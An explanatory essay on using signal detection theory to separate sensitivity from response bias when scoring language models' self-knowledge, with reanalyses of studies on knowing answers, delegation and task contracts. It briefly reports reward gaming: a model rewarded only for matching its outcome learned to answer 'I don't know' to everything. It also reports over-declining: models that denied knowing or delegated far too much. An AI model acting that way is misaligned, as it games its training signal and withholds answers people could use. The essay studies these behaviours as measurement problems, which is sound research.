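# Separating sensitivity from response bias when scoring AI self-knowledge

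## Hits, false alarms and the threshold for saying yes

Signal detection theory is a way of scoring yes-or-no judgments that separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well the responses distinguish cases where yes is right from cases where no is right. Response bias is a lean towards one answer whatever the case. The percentage of right answers mixes the two.

Separating sensitivity from response bias matters in research on AI self-knowledge because much of that research uses yes-or-no questions. Researchers ask a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) whether it knows the answer to a question, whether an answer it just gave is wrong, whether it wrote a certain text, whether something is altering its internal processing, or whether the current conversation is a test. A model can score well because it distinguishes the cases where yes is correct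 from those where it isn't, or because it often answers yes and yes is often correct.

The theory comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time someone lifts it. Psychologists extended the idea to yes-or-no tasks in the 1950s, and Green and Swets published an influential book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. In 1949, before the theory existed to explain it, a president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which seemed disturbing and mysterious. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes part of this disagreement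 to differences in the radiologists' response biases.

Signal detection theory can be used to score language models' answers without making any claim about how the models think. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied it to three models and stated explicitly that it served as a measurement framework, not as an account of their cognition.

### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no test has two kinds of case and two possible answers, which makes four outcomes.

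| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes is right | Hit | Miss |
| No is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of top-row cases in which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for the bottom row. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe the whole performance.

Each rate is calculated from a single row, so neither depends on the base rate, the share of test cases in which yes is the right answer. This helps when the two kinds of case are unequal in number. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. One set contained 239 AI messages and 61 human ones. The imbalance made the estimates less precise but did not shift them.

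A test that contains only the top row has no false-alarm rate. Wixted gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person scores 100%, but may have either an excellent memory or no memory of the faces and a habit of saying yes. Wixted calls one-sided tests a "surprisingly common mistake". It is an easy one to make with AI, for example by showing a model only its own texts and counting how often it identifies them as its own.

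### Two curves and a threshold

To calculate sensitivity from the two rates, the theory assumes that each case gives the model some amount of evidence for yes, and that this amount varies from case to case. On a graph, the evidence from the no-cases forms one bell curve, and the evidence from the yes-cases forms another, further to the right if the model can distinguish them at all. The curves usually overlap. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold somewhere along the axis.

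The hit rate is then the share of the yes-curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the no-curve to the right of it. Both rates rise as the threshold moves left and fall as it moves right. A model can raise its hits and lower its false alarms at the same time only if the curves overlap less.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced d-prime), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation:

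d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into standard-deviation units on a normal curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, 0.16 becomes about −1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. If F is 0.16, the threshold lies one standard deviation above the peak of the no-curve, and if H is 0.84, it lies one standard deviation below the peak of the yes-curve. With both values, the peaks are two standard deviations apart, so d' is 2.

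The position of the threshold is the criterion, c, measured from the point halfway between the peaks:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the model leans neither way. In what follows, a negative c means a lean towards yes and a positive c means a lean towards no. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so it helps to check a paper's formula before comparing its values with those from other papers.

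A d' of 0 means that the answers do not distinguish the two kinds of case. The value can also fall below 0, either by chance in a small sample or because the evidence for "yes" tends to be stronger when the correct answer is "no". Response bias cannot make the true value negative. As Laubrock points out, a bias towards answering "human" moves the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot make human texts look more AI-like than AI texts do.

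The criterion, c, reflects every cause of a model's lean toward yes or no. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a certain tool would be wise in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and most models said yes too rarely. To find out why, they also asked the reverse question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant go ahead. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution was largely a preference for the word "No". The other twelve were still cautious after correcting for that preference. A value of c therefore gives the size and direction of a lean, but finding its cause takes another experiment.

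### Equal sensitivity, unequal scores

Take two models, each tested on 1,000 yes-cases and 1,000 no-cases. The numbers follow an example that Wixted uses for human memory.

Model A has 840 hits and 160 false alarms, so H is 0.84 and F is 0.16. Its d' is about 2 and its c is 0. Model B has 977 hits and 500 false alarms, so H is 0.977 and F is 0.50. Its d' is z(0.977) − z(0.50), or about 2 − 0 = 2, and its c is about −1. Under the equal-variance model, B separates the two kinds of case as well as A does, but it answers yes on less evidence.

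The table shows how the usual scores treat them, with a third model that says yes to everything.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.977 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, 10% base rate | 84% | 55% | 10% |
| Accuracy, 50% base rate | 84% | 74% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 90% base rate | 84% | 93% | 90% |
| F1, 50% base rate | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| F1, 90% base rate | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
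| d' | 2 | 2 | 0 |

By hit rate alone, the model that always says yes is the best of the three. By accuracy, A is ten points ahead of B when half the cases are yes-cases, but B is nine points ahead of A when nine in ten are. At that higher base rate, A also scores below the model that always says yes. The models themselves are the same in every row. Accuracy is the base rate times H, plus the proportion of no-cases times 1 − F, so leaning towards yes raises accuracy on a test with many yes-cases and lowers it on a test with few.

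F1, a popular score in machine learning, combines the hit rate with precision, the share of yes-answers that are right. Its formula, 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), leaves out correct rejections, so it favours saying yes. On a balanced test, a model that answers by coin toss scores 0.50 and a model that always says yes scores 0.67, although neither can tell the cases apart.

Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, removes the effect of the base rate. It still mixes sensitivity with bias, so A gets 84% and B gets 74% whatever the base rate. It can also hide a difference in bias. On When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model calls an outside tool when it needs one, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including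 many where it should not. The two models separate the cases about equally well but need opposite corrections.

A lean toward one answer is not always a fault. If yes is the right answer in nine cases out of ten and all errors count equally, a model with a d' of 2 gets the most answers right with c at about −1.1. Model B's c is close to that, so its threshold suits such a test but would be a bad one for a test where yes is rarely right. On either test, c is not evidence that the model can tell the cases apart.

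### Graded answers, the ROC curve and AUROC

If a model answers only yes or no, its answers reflect a single threshold. If it gives a graded answer, such as a confidence from 1 to 6, the researcher can try several thresholds afterwards. Counting only a 6 as yes gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting 5 and 6 gives another, and continuing down the scale gives five pairs in all. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Models A and B lie at different points on the same curve.

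The area under the curve, AUROC, measures sensitivity without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random yes-case gets a higher score than a random no-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two sets of scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the area is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard-deviation units back into a proportion. A and B both have a d' of 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

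Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so Laubrock did not need to ask for a confidence rating. Laubrock scored each text by subtracting the log probability of the answer "Mensch" (German for human) from that of "KI" (AI). These scores put all the texts on one scale of evidence. AUROC is calculated from their order, and d' from AUROC. Laubrock computed c at the natural threshold of 0, where the two answers are equally probable. This method can reveal sensitivity even in a model that almost always gives the same answer.

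AUROC contains no information about the threshold, so two models with the same area may behave very differently when they have to say yes or no. Cacioli therefore argues for reporting c alongside it. AUROC also needs graded scores. If someone computes it from yes-or-no answers by joining the one available point to the corners of the plot with straight lines, the area is (1 + H − F) ÷ 2, which is balanced accuracy. Response bias would then affect the score again, with model A getting 0.84 and model B 0.74.

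Short rating scales have a milder form of the problem. Joining a few points with straight lines misses some of the area under the curve, and the amount missed depends on where the points lie. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a large enough shift in bias made the area from a six-point scale differ between two conditions of equal sensitivity. Scores with many distinct values, like log probabilities, miss much less of the area.

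### Forced choice and position bias

Another way to avoid the threshold is a forced-choice test, in which the model has to pick which of several items has the property instead of answering yes or no. For example, it might have to pick which of two texts it wrote. A general readiness to say yes cannot help, because every answer is a choice of item.

With two options, the model should pick the item with more evidence. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has a mean of d' and, since both items vary, a standard deviation of √2. The share of correct choices is the chance that this difference is positive:

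share correct = Φ(d'/√2)

Expected accuracy in a two-way choice has the same formula as AUROC, because AUROC is the chance that a yes-case scores higher than a no-case. Models A and B would both score 92%. This represents the same sensitivity as 84% on an unbiased yes-or-no test, so percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable. Chance accuracy also falls with more options, to 25% with four and 10% with ten.

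Forced choice is free of bias only if the model does not favour one of the options beforehand, as Stanislaw and Todorov state. Language models often do favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, which is called position bias. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites figures for two older models on 1,000 balanced four-option questions. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. A model without position bias would choose each letter about 25% of the time.

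Newer and larger models show less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias shrinks clearly with size and that prompting models to think step by step reduces it in almost all of them. However, some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, became more biased when the prompt included five worked examples. *GYROval* reports that step-by-step prompting does not eliminate the bias, which is compatible with the reduction found in the other paper. Test designers should therefore not assume that the bias is gone.

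How much position bias distorts the score depends on the test's design. Suppose a model with a d' of 2 treats the first of two options as if it carried two extra units of evidence. It will be right 99.8% of the time when the correct item comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the researcher always puts the correct item first, the model looks almost perfect. If the order is random, its accuracy averages 75%, well below the 92% it would reach without the bias. Random order therefore keeps position bias from inflating the score but not from lowering it, so a model that can tell the items apart quite well may still do poorly on a forced-choice test.

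The remedy is to record the two orders separately. If "first" counts as yes, H is 0.9977 and F is 0.50. The difference between their z values is 2.83, and dividing it by √2 recovers a d' of 2. Graded scores allow a simpler remedy. Laubrock asked the question with the answer options in both orders and averaged the two scores for each text, which cancels out a constant preference for one position.

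### When a rate is 0 or 1

Tests of self-knowledge often produce no false alarms, or no misses. The formula for d' then gives no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity.

The most common corrections for rates of 0 or 1 make small adjustments to the counts. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind, before computing the rates. Its advocates apply it to all the data, even when no rate is 0 or 1. An older rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to compute the rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two on simulated data with a known d'. The log-linear correction was generally more accurate, and its bias was always towards underestimating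 d'. The 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate d', sometimes badly. For example, with a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, its average estimate was 0.56.

No correction can supply information the data lack. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 80% and no false alarms. The log-linear correction gives a d' of 2.4 with ten cases of each kind, 3.2 with 50 of each, and 3.9 with 500 of each. The observed rates are the same each time, and d' rises only because larger samples rule out smaller false-alarm rates. A d' based on zero false alarms is best read as "high" rather than as a precise value.

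Unequal numbers of cases cause a worse problem. A model that says yes to all of 90 yes-cases and all of 10 no-cases has no sensitivity, but the log-linear correction turns its hit and false-alarm rates into 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, which gives a d' of 0.85. When both rates are 1, or both are 0, most researchers set d' to 0, which is sensible here.

Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) point out in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* that d' becomes unstable as the hit or false-alarm rate approaches 0 or 1. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.02 changes d' by 0.27, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes d' by only 0.03. Sensitivity is therefore hardest to estimate precisely from yes-or-no answers for models with a strong bias toward either answer.

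### When the two curves differ in width

The discussion of d' so far assumes two normal curves with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, d' changes with the threshold even though the curves stay the same.

If the no-curve has a standard deviation of 1, the yes-curve has a standard deviation of 1.25, and their peaks are 2 units apart, a threshold at the peak of the no-curve gives H = 0.95, F = 0.50 and d' = 1.6. Moving the threshold up to the peak of the yes-curve gives H = 0.50, F = 0.02 and d' = 2.0. Someone using d' to compare two prompts that differ only in how cautious they make the model would wrongly conclude that the more cautious prompt improved its self-knowledge.

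The ratio in this example, 1 to 1.25, is typical in studies of human memory. Levi and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments with that ratio, in which two conditions had the same curves and differed only in bias. With 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d' led to a false finding of different sensitivity every time. Collecting more data made the problem worse by making the spurious difference more significant. That ought to worry anyone who tests language models, where running thousands of trials is easy. Cacioli also found unequal widths in all three models he tested.

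Levi and colleagues recommend a different measure, d_a, which takes the ratio of widths into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the no-curve divided by that of the yes-curve. In the example, s is 0.8 and d_a is 1.77 at either threshold. A researcher cannot estimate s from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so they need graded answers, which give several points on the ROC curve. d_a still assumes that both curves are normal.

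The claim that models A and B are equally sensitive assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. If evidence were all-or-none, so that a model either recognises a case or guesses, the right measure would be H − F, and A would score higher, 0.68 against 0.48. The yes-or-no answers alone cannot show which assumption is correct. The choice of measure hardly matters when two conditions have similar false-alarm rates, but when their thresholds are far apart, a modest difference in d' is weak evidence of a difference in sensitivity.

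### Judgments about the world and judgments about one's own answers

The theory began with judgments about the world, such as whether there was a tone, whether an X-ray is abnormal, or what the capital of Australia is. These are type 1 judgments. A type 2 judgment is about whether one's own type 1 judgment is right. "Did you write this text?" is a type 1 question, even though it concerns the model itself, because it is about who wrote the text. "Is the answer you just gave correct?" is a type 2 question.

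*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) applies hits and false alarms to confidence judgments. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers about which the judge is confident, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the corresponding share of wrong answers. Varying the level of confidence that counts as high gives a type 2 ROC curve.

The researcher chooses the base rate in a type 1 test, but in a type 2 test it depends on the model's own ability. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and always says "yes, that is correct" will be right about itself 90% of the time, even with no self-knowledge. A weaker model with the same habit will look less self-aware only because it knows less. If the question is instead "is your answer wrong?", the same confidence produces a bias towards no.

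Putting type 2 rates into the formula for d' is not enough either, because correct and wrong answers do not form two normal curves of equal width, even when the type 1 evidence does. Barrett and colleagues show that a type 2 d' changes with both the threshold for the answer and the threshold for confidence. The area under the type 2 ROC curve avoids the assumption about shape, but it still rises when the task gets easier. Meta-d' was developed to address this dependence by expressing type 2 sensitivity on the scale of d', so that one can compare it with sensitivity on the task itself.

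## Asking a model whether it knows the answer

A researcher can ask a model to judge its knowledge before it answers a question, or to judge an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they know the answer. They called this P(IK), for "I know", and distinguished it from P(True), the probability that a given answer is right. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) treat P(IK) as a direct precedent for their own tests of how models judge themselves in advance.

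### The two-question protocol

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model about each trivia question in two separate conversations. In one, the model answers the question in a few keywords. In the other, it is asked whether it knows the answer, and should say "Yes" if it knows and is sure, or "No" if it doesn't know or is uncertain. Because the conversations are separate, the model can't see its own answer and defend it. The questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers, so they involve little reasoning.

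"Yes" is the right reply when the model's answer in the other conversation is correct. The hit rate is the share of "yes" replies among questions the model answers correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share among questions it answers wrongly. The base rate is the model's accuracy at trivia.

The obvious score is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matches whether it answers correctly. Park and colleagues report it but warn against relying on it, because a model that is good at trivia can score highly by always saying yes.

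### Rebuilding the hit and false-alarm rates

Park and colleagues publish d' but not the hit and false-alarm rates used to calculate it. They do publish the model's accuracy, the share of questions to which it said yes, and the share of those yes-answers that were wrong, which together are enough to calculate both rates.

Take Gemini 3 Flash and imagine 10,000 questions. It says yes to 96.34% of them, or 9,634. Of these, 6.72% go with a wrong answer, which makes 647 false alarms. Its accuracy is 92.68%, so it answers 732 questions wrongly in all. The false-alarm rate is 647 ÷ 732, or 0.88. The other 8,987 yes-answers are hits, out of 9,268 correct answers, so the hit rate is 0.97. In general:

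F = yes ratio × share of yes-answers that were wrong ÷ (1 − accuracy)

H = yes ratio × share of yes-answers that were right ÷ accuracy

The same steps work for the other two commercial models, and the d' values that come out match the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −1.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −1.2 |
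| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

Gemini ranks first by agreement and Claude ranks last. Ranking by d' reverses the order, although the difference between Claude and GPT is too small to be meaningful. Gemini reports knowing the answer to 88% of the questions it gets wrong.

All three models have lower agreement than if they had always said yes, which would have made agreement equal to accuracy. The gap is largest for Claude, at about eleven points. Out of 1,000 questions, Claude says no to 32 of the 68 it gets wrong, but also to 146 that it gets right, so more than four in five of its "no" answers are mistaken. Yet it is at least as good as the other two at separating the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model with Claude's accuracy and sensitivity would maximise agreement by saying yes to practically everything, with a threshold at a c of about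 −2.8.

The new ranking is uncertain because the thresholds are a full unit apart and the equal-width assumption behind d' is not expected to hold for type 2 judgments. If the curve for correctly answered questions were a quarter wider than the other, GPT would rank first by d_a (1.20), Claude second (1.06) and Gemini third (1.01). If it were a fifth narrower, the order would be Claude (0.82), GPT (0.67) and Gemini (0.33). Gemini is last in both cases, but by very different margins. Accuracy also differs between the models, and d' in a type 2 test does not correct for that. Meta-d' would, but as Park and colleagues point out, it needs a task with two possible answers, and open-ended trivia allows many.

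The versions tested date from late 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September, GPT 5.2 from December, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. They are about a year old, and their thresholds can't be used to predict those of later models, because developers can change how readily a model answers yes with each round of training.

### Training small models to know what they know

Small open models did much worse in the same test. Park and colleagues measured a d' between 0.04 and 0.64 for five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They then trained each model for 750 rounds with their method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA). Each round makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, tests every copy on 256 questions, and shifts the model's weights towards the changes that did best.

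A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for a yes or no that matches the outcome. Both points are necessary because, when the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made it easy to match the outcome by saying no.

The rates before and after training, rebuilt in the same way as above, are as follows.

| Model | H | F | d' | c |
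|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.93 | −0.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.4 → −0.4 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.20 → 0.69 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.92 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.17 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.39 | 0.20 → 0.89 | 1.1 → −0.2 |

Only the smallest model improved by keeping its hits and cutting its false alarms. Training moved the other four models' thresholds a long way towards yes. Their false alarms increased, but their hits rose faster. For the 7B model, much of the visible change came from the shift in threshold.

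For the three Qwen models, Park and colleagues also computed AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, from the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No". It rose from between 0.60 and 0.68 before training to about 0.75 after, which supports a real gain in sensitivity. But it also makes the smallest model's gain look less dramatic. That model's AUROC before training was 0.67, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.63 under the equal-variance model, compared with 0.20 from its yes-or-no answers. Its probabilities already contained information that was not reflected in those answers, and perhaps half of the improvement came from the model learning to use it.

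Training methods other than ESMA also work. On the smallest model, ordinary supervised training reached a d' of 0.40 and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reached 0.70. ESMA raised d' by only 0.05 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which started at 0.90.

### Checks for other shortcuts

A trained model might have learned something narrower than judging its own knowledge, such as a habit tied to the prompt or to the topics most common in TriviaQA. Park and colleagues ran several checks for this, of varying strength.

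The check on other question sets is the most convincing. Without further training, all three Qwen models improved on three collections of factual questions, FreebaseQA, NQ Open and WebQuestions. The smallest model's d' rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on NQ Open and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. The gains were smaller on grade-school science questions that need some reasoning, where the same model's d' rose from 0.08 to 0.22.

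To test whether the result depended on the prompt, the researchers replaced the two questions with one and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In the 3B model, agreement between abstaining and being unable to answer rose from 60% to 78%. This is again raw agreement, so a better-placed threshold could account for some of the rise.

The tests in other languages clearly show response bias. The untrained 1.5B model had 13% agreement in Chinese and 73% in Korean, although it answered fewer than 7% of the questions correctly in each language. The published figures are consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 0.93 in Chinese and 0.25 in Korean. The model claimed to know nearly every answer in Chinese and denied knowing most answers in Korean, and in both languages its claims did little to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't (d' was 0.08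 in Chinese and 0.27 in Korean). After training, agreement in Chinese fell to 8% even though d' rose to 0.29.

A model may say yes because the names in a question are familiar. As a last check, Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by teaching the 1.5B model facts from FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events, and then applying ESMA using only TriviaQA. On the invented facts, d' rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model refers to its internal state.

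That result is fragile. In the published figures, accuracy on these questions after training was 51.09% and agreement was 48.97%. A model with the same accuracy that always said no would have had 48.91% agreement. Agreement so close to that baseline is compatible with a d' of 0.65 only if the model said no to well over 99% of the questions. The 0.65 therefore depends on a handful of yes-answers, and estimates of d' are least stable when one answer is that rare.

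R-Tuning, which teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, raised the agreement between a 1.5B Qwen model's claims to know answers and its actual correctness from 60% to 78%, while d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Agreement rose because the model's accuracy had dropped to 21% and it denied knowing the answer to almost every question. Always saying no would have given 79% agreement. Because the negative d' comes from very few yes-answers, it is not evidence of inverted self-knowledge.

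### How hard a question looks

Even with many hits, few false alarms and a large sample, a positive d' may not come from any access to the model's own state, because some questions look harder than others. Anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the running time of an obscure album track. A model can make the same guess about itself and will often be right.

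This shortcut can produce a large d'. Suppose half of the questions look easy and a model answers 70% of them correctly, while the other half look hard and it answers 30% correctly. The model says yes to every easy-looking question and no to every hard-looking one. Someone who knew nothing about the model could give the same yes-or-no answers by reading the questions. The hit rate is 0.7 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3, which gives a d' of 1.05, higher than any value Park and colleagues report on TriviaQA.

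Signal detection theory cannot reveal this because it does not cover where the evidence came from. To address the problem, Park and colleagues also tested with other question sets and with made-up facts. New question sets rule out habits specific to TriviaQA, but not a general sense of difficulty, since obscure questions look obscure in every set.

### The critique of May 2026

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of metacognition. Its main lesson is that such experiments need a baseline that is given only the input. Neither kind uses the two-question protocol, so the lesson applies here by analogy.

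One kind of test is called biofeedback. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had each model read sentences describing good and bad behaviour, measured its activations along some direction, and sorted the sentences into two groups by the result. They then showed the model examples with their group labels and asked it to label new sentences. The models scored well above chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their own activations.

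Singh and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. If the direction roughly corresponds to whether the behaviour is wrong, a model can do the task by judging the behaviour. They tested this on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For directions that come from the main patterns of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the input's word representations, before any processing by the model's layers, did about as well as the model. For directions fitted to the ethical labels, they shuffled the labels before fitting, so that the resulting direction was still a property of the model's activations but no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. On these directions, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always naming the more common group.

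The same pattern appeared in a related test of whether a model follows its own knowledge or contradictory information in the prompt. On one set of three-way labels, Gemma 3 27B predicted its own internal measurements with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the two competing answers reached 55%.

The other kind of experiment is concept injection, in which researchers add a vector representing a concept to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often labelled these trials as injections too. With a third option for manipulated text, the models could not reliably distinguish the two interventions. Singh and colleagues conclude that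 the models may detect an anomaly without identifying whether it is in the text or in their own processing.

The critique does more to weaken the evidence for self-access than to show that models lack it. When a classifier matches a model's score, the score is no longer a reason to think that the model must have used cues other than the classifier's, though it may still have done so. A model that fails on an arbitrary, shuffled direction could also still have access to a few states that matter more, such as confidence. The three-option test is itself subject to response bias. Gemma strongly preferred "no intervention", Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported anything, and Llama favoured "injected thought". Percentages alone can't separate these preferences from an inability to tell the conditions apart.

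When we ask a model "do you know the answer?", the baseline would be a classifier, or another model, that reads only the question and predicts whether the first model will answer correctly. Only sensitivity beyond that baseline would count as evidence of self-access.

### Handing the question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to avoid self-reports. In his Delegate Game, which borrows from tests of uncertainty in animals, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which ones the teammate answered correctly, so that the model can estimate the teammate's ability. A separate test beforehand records which questions the model itself gets right.

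In signal detection terms, choosing to answer is a "yes". A hit is answering a question that the model got right in the earlier test, and a false alarm is answering one it got wrong. The best threshold depends on how good the teammate is. A model should pass more questions to a strong teammate than to a weak one, and every question to a perfect one.

Ackerman tested models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on science and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He measured the correlation between whether a model had answered a question correctly beforehand and whether it then chose to answer it, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of what share of college-educated people would know the answer.

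Many models had a correlation above zero, but it never exceeded 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when correctness was replaced with the model's uncertainty over the answer options, measured from its token probabilities. The visible signs of difficulty predicted the decisions about as well, and often better. The models also used these signs poorly, since nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegating were associated with *higher* accuracy. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numeric answers more often, although they were better than average at them.

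Thresholds varied widely. Nearly all models delegated more to a better teammate, but some hardly delegated at all, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in all but one comparison. Ackerman suspects this lean comes from training that shapes a model's personality, and he thinks it may well explain GPT-5's weak results in the game.

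An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows how a score that ignores the threshold can understate self-knowledge. It first used accuracy lift, the gain in accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer. Eight of 11 models gained on multiple-choice science questions but only two on short factual ones, so most seemed unable to judge their factual knowledge. Separating the two kinds of error showed that GPT-4o had answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had delegated too often. When the report instead correlated models' choices with their correctness, most models showed some self-knowledge on every question set. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too much overall, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little. These tendencies persisted in a version without a teammate, so they do not seem to come from misjudging the teammate's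 ability.

Correlations are better than accuracy lift, but response bias still affects them. If half of the questions are answerable and d' is 1, the correlation between choice and correctness is 0.38 with the threshold in the middle (c = 0) and 0.24 with c = −1.5. A model that rarely delegates will therefore look less self-aware than it is. Reporting d' and c from the same data alongside the correlation would show how much of the difference between models is due to response bias.

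The game makes models rely less on how hard questions look. Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were of getting each question right. Compared with the decisions in the game, these reports in most cases followed visible signs of difficulty more closely and the models' own uncertainty less closely. This makes delegation a somewhat better test than self-report, though he accepts that he may not have removed every outside cue.

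### When the threshold alone earns money

A threshold matters more when mistakes are penalized. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to solve a programming task. A success earned one dollar, a failure cost one dollar, and declining cost nothing. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and showed it the results of its earlier contracts.

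If a yes counts as accepting the contract, the average profit per contract with these stakes is (H − F) ÷ 2. A model with a d' of 0.5 that accepts almost everything (c = −1.5) earns about 3 cents per contract. Moving its threshold to the middle (c = 0) raises this to about 10 cents, even though the model is no better at telling the tasks it can do from those it can't.

At first Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting roughly half, and its profits rose. It did not get better at ranking the tasks by its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models whose profits rose greatly, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. These models gained mainly because they accepted fewer contracts after failing, and they got only slightly better at telling which tasks to avoid, as measured by AUROC. GPT-4.1 went on accepting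 nearly as many contracts as before and earned about nothing.

### Comparing a model with another model

Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the difficulty shortcut. They study "capability self-assessment", in which a model chooses whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. Before training, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters chose to solve all 722 programming problems, but solved only 56% and 68% of them, respectively, in a single attempt. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices on mathematics or science questions, the models chose to solve between 83% and 92% of the programming problems.

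The researchers also measure how often a model delegates separately from how well it chooses which problems to delegate. On mathematics questions, a 4B model trained on a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. But it often picked the wrong ones, so only 79.0% of its choices were right, compared with 81.8% if it had always chosen to solve. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

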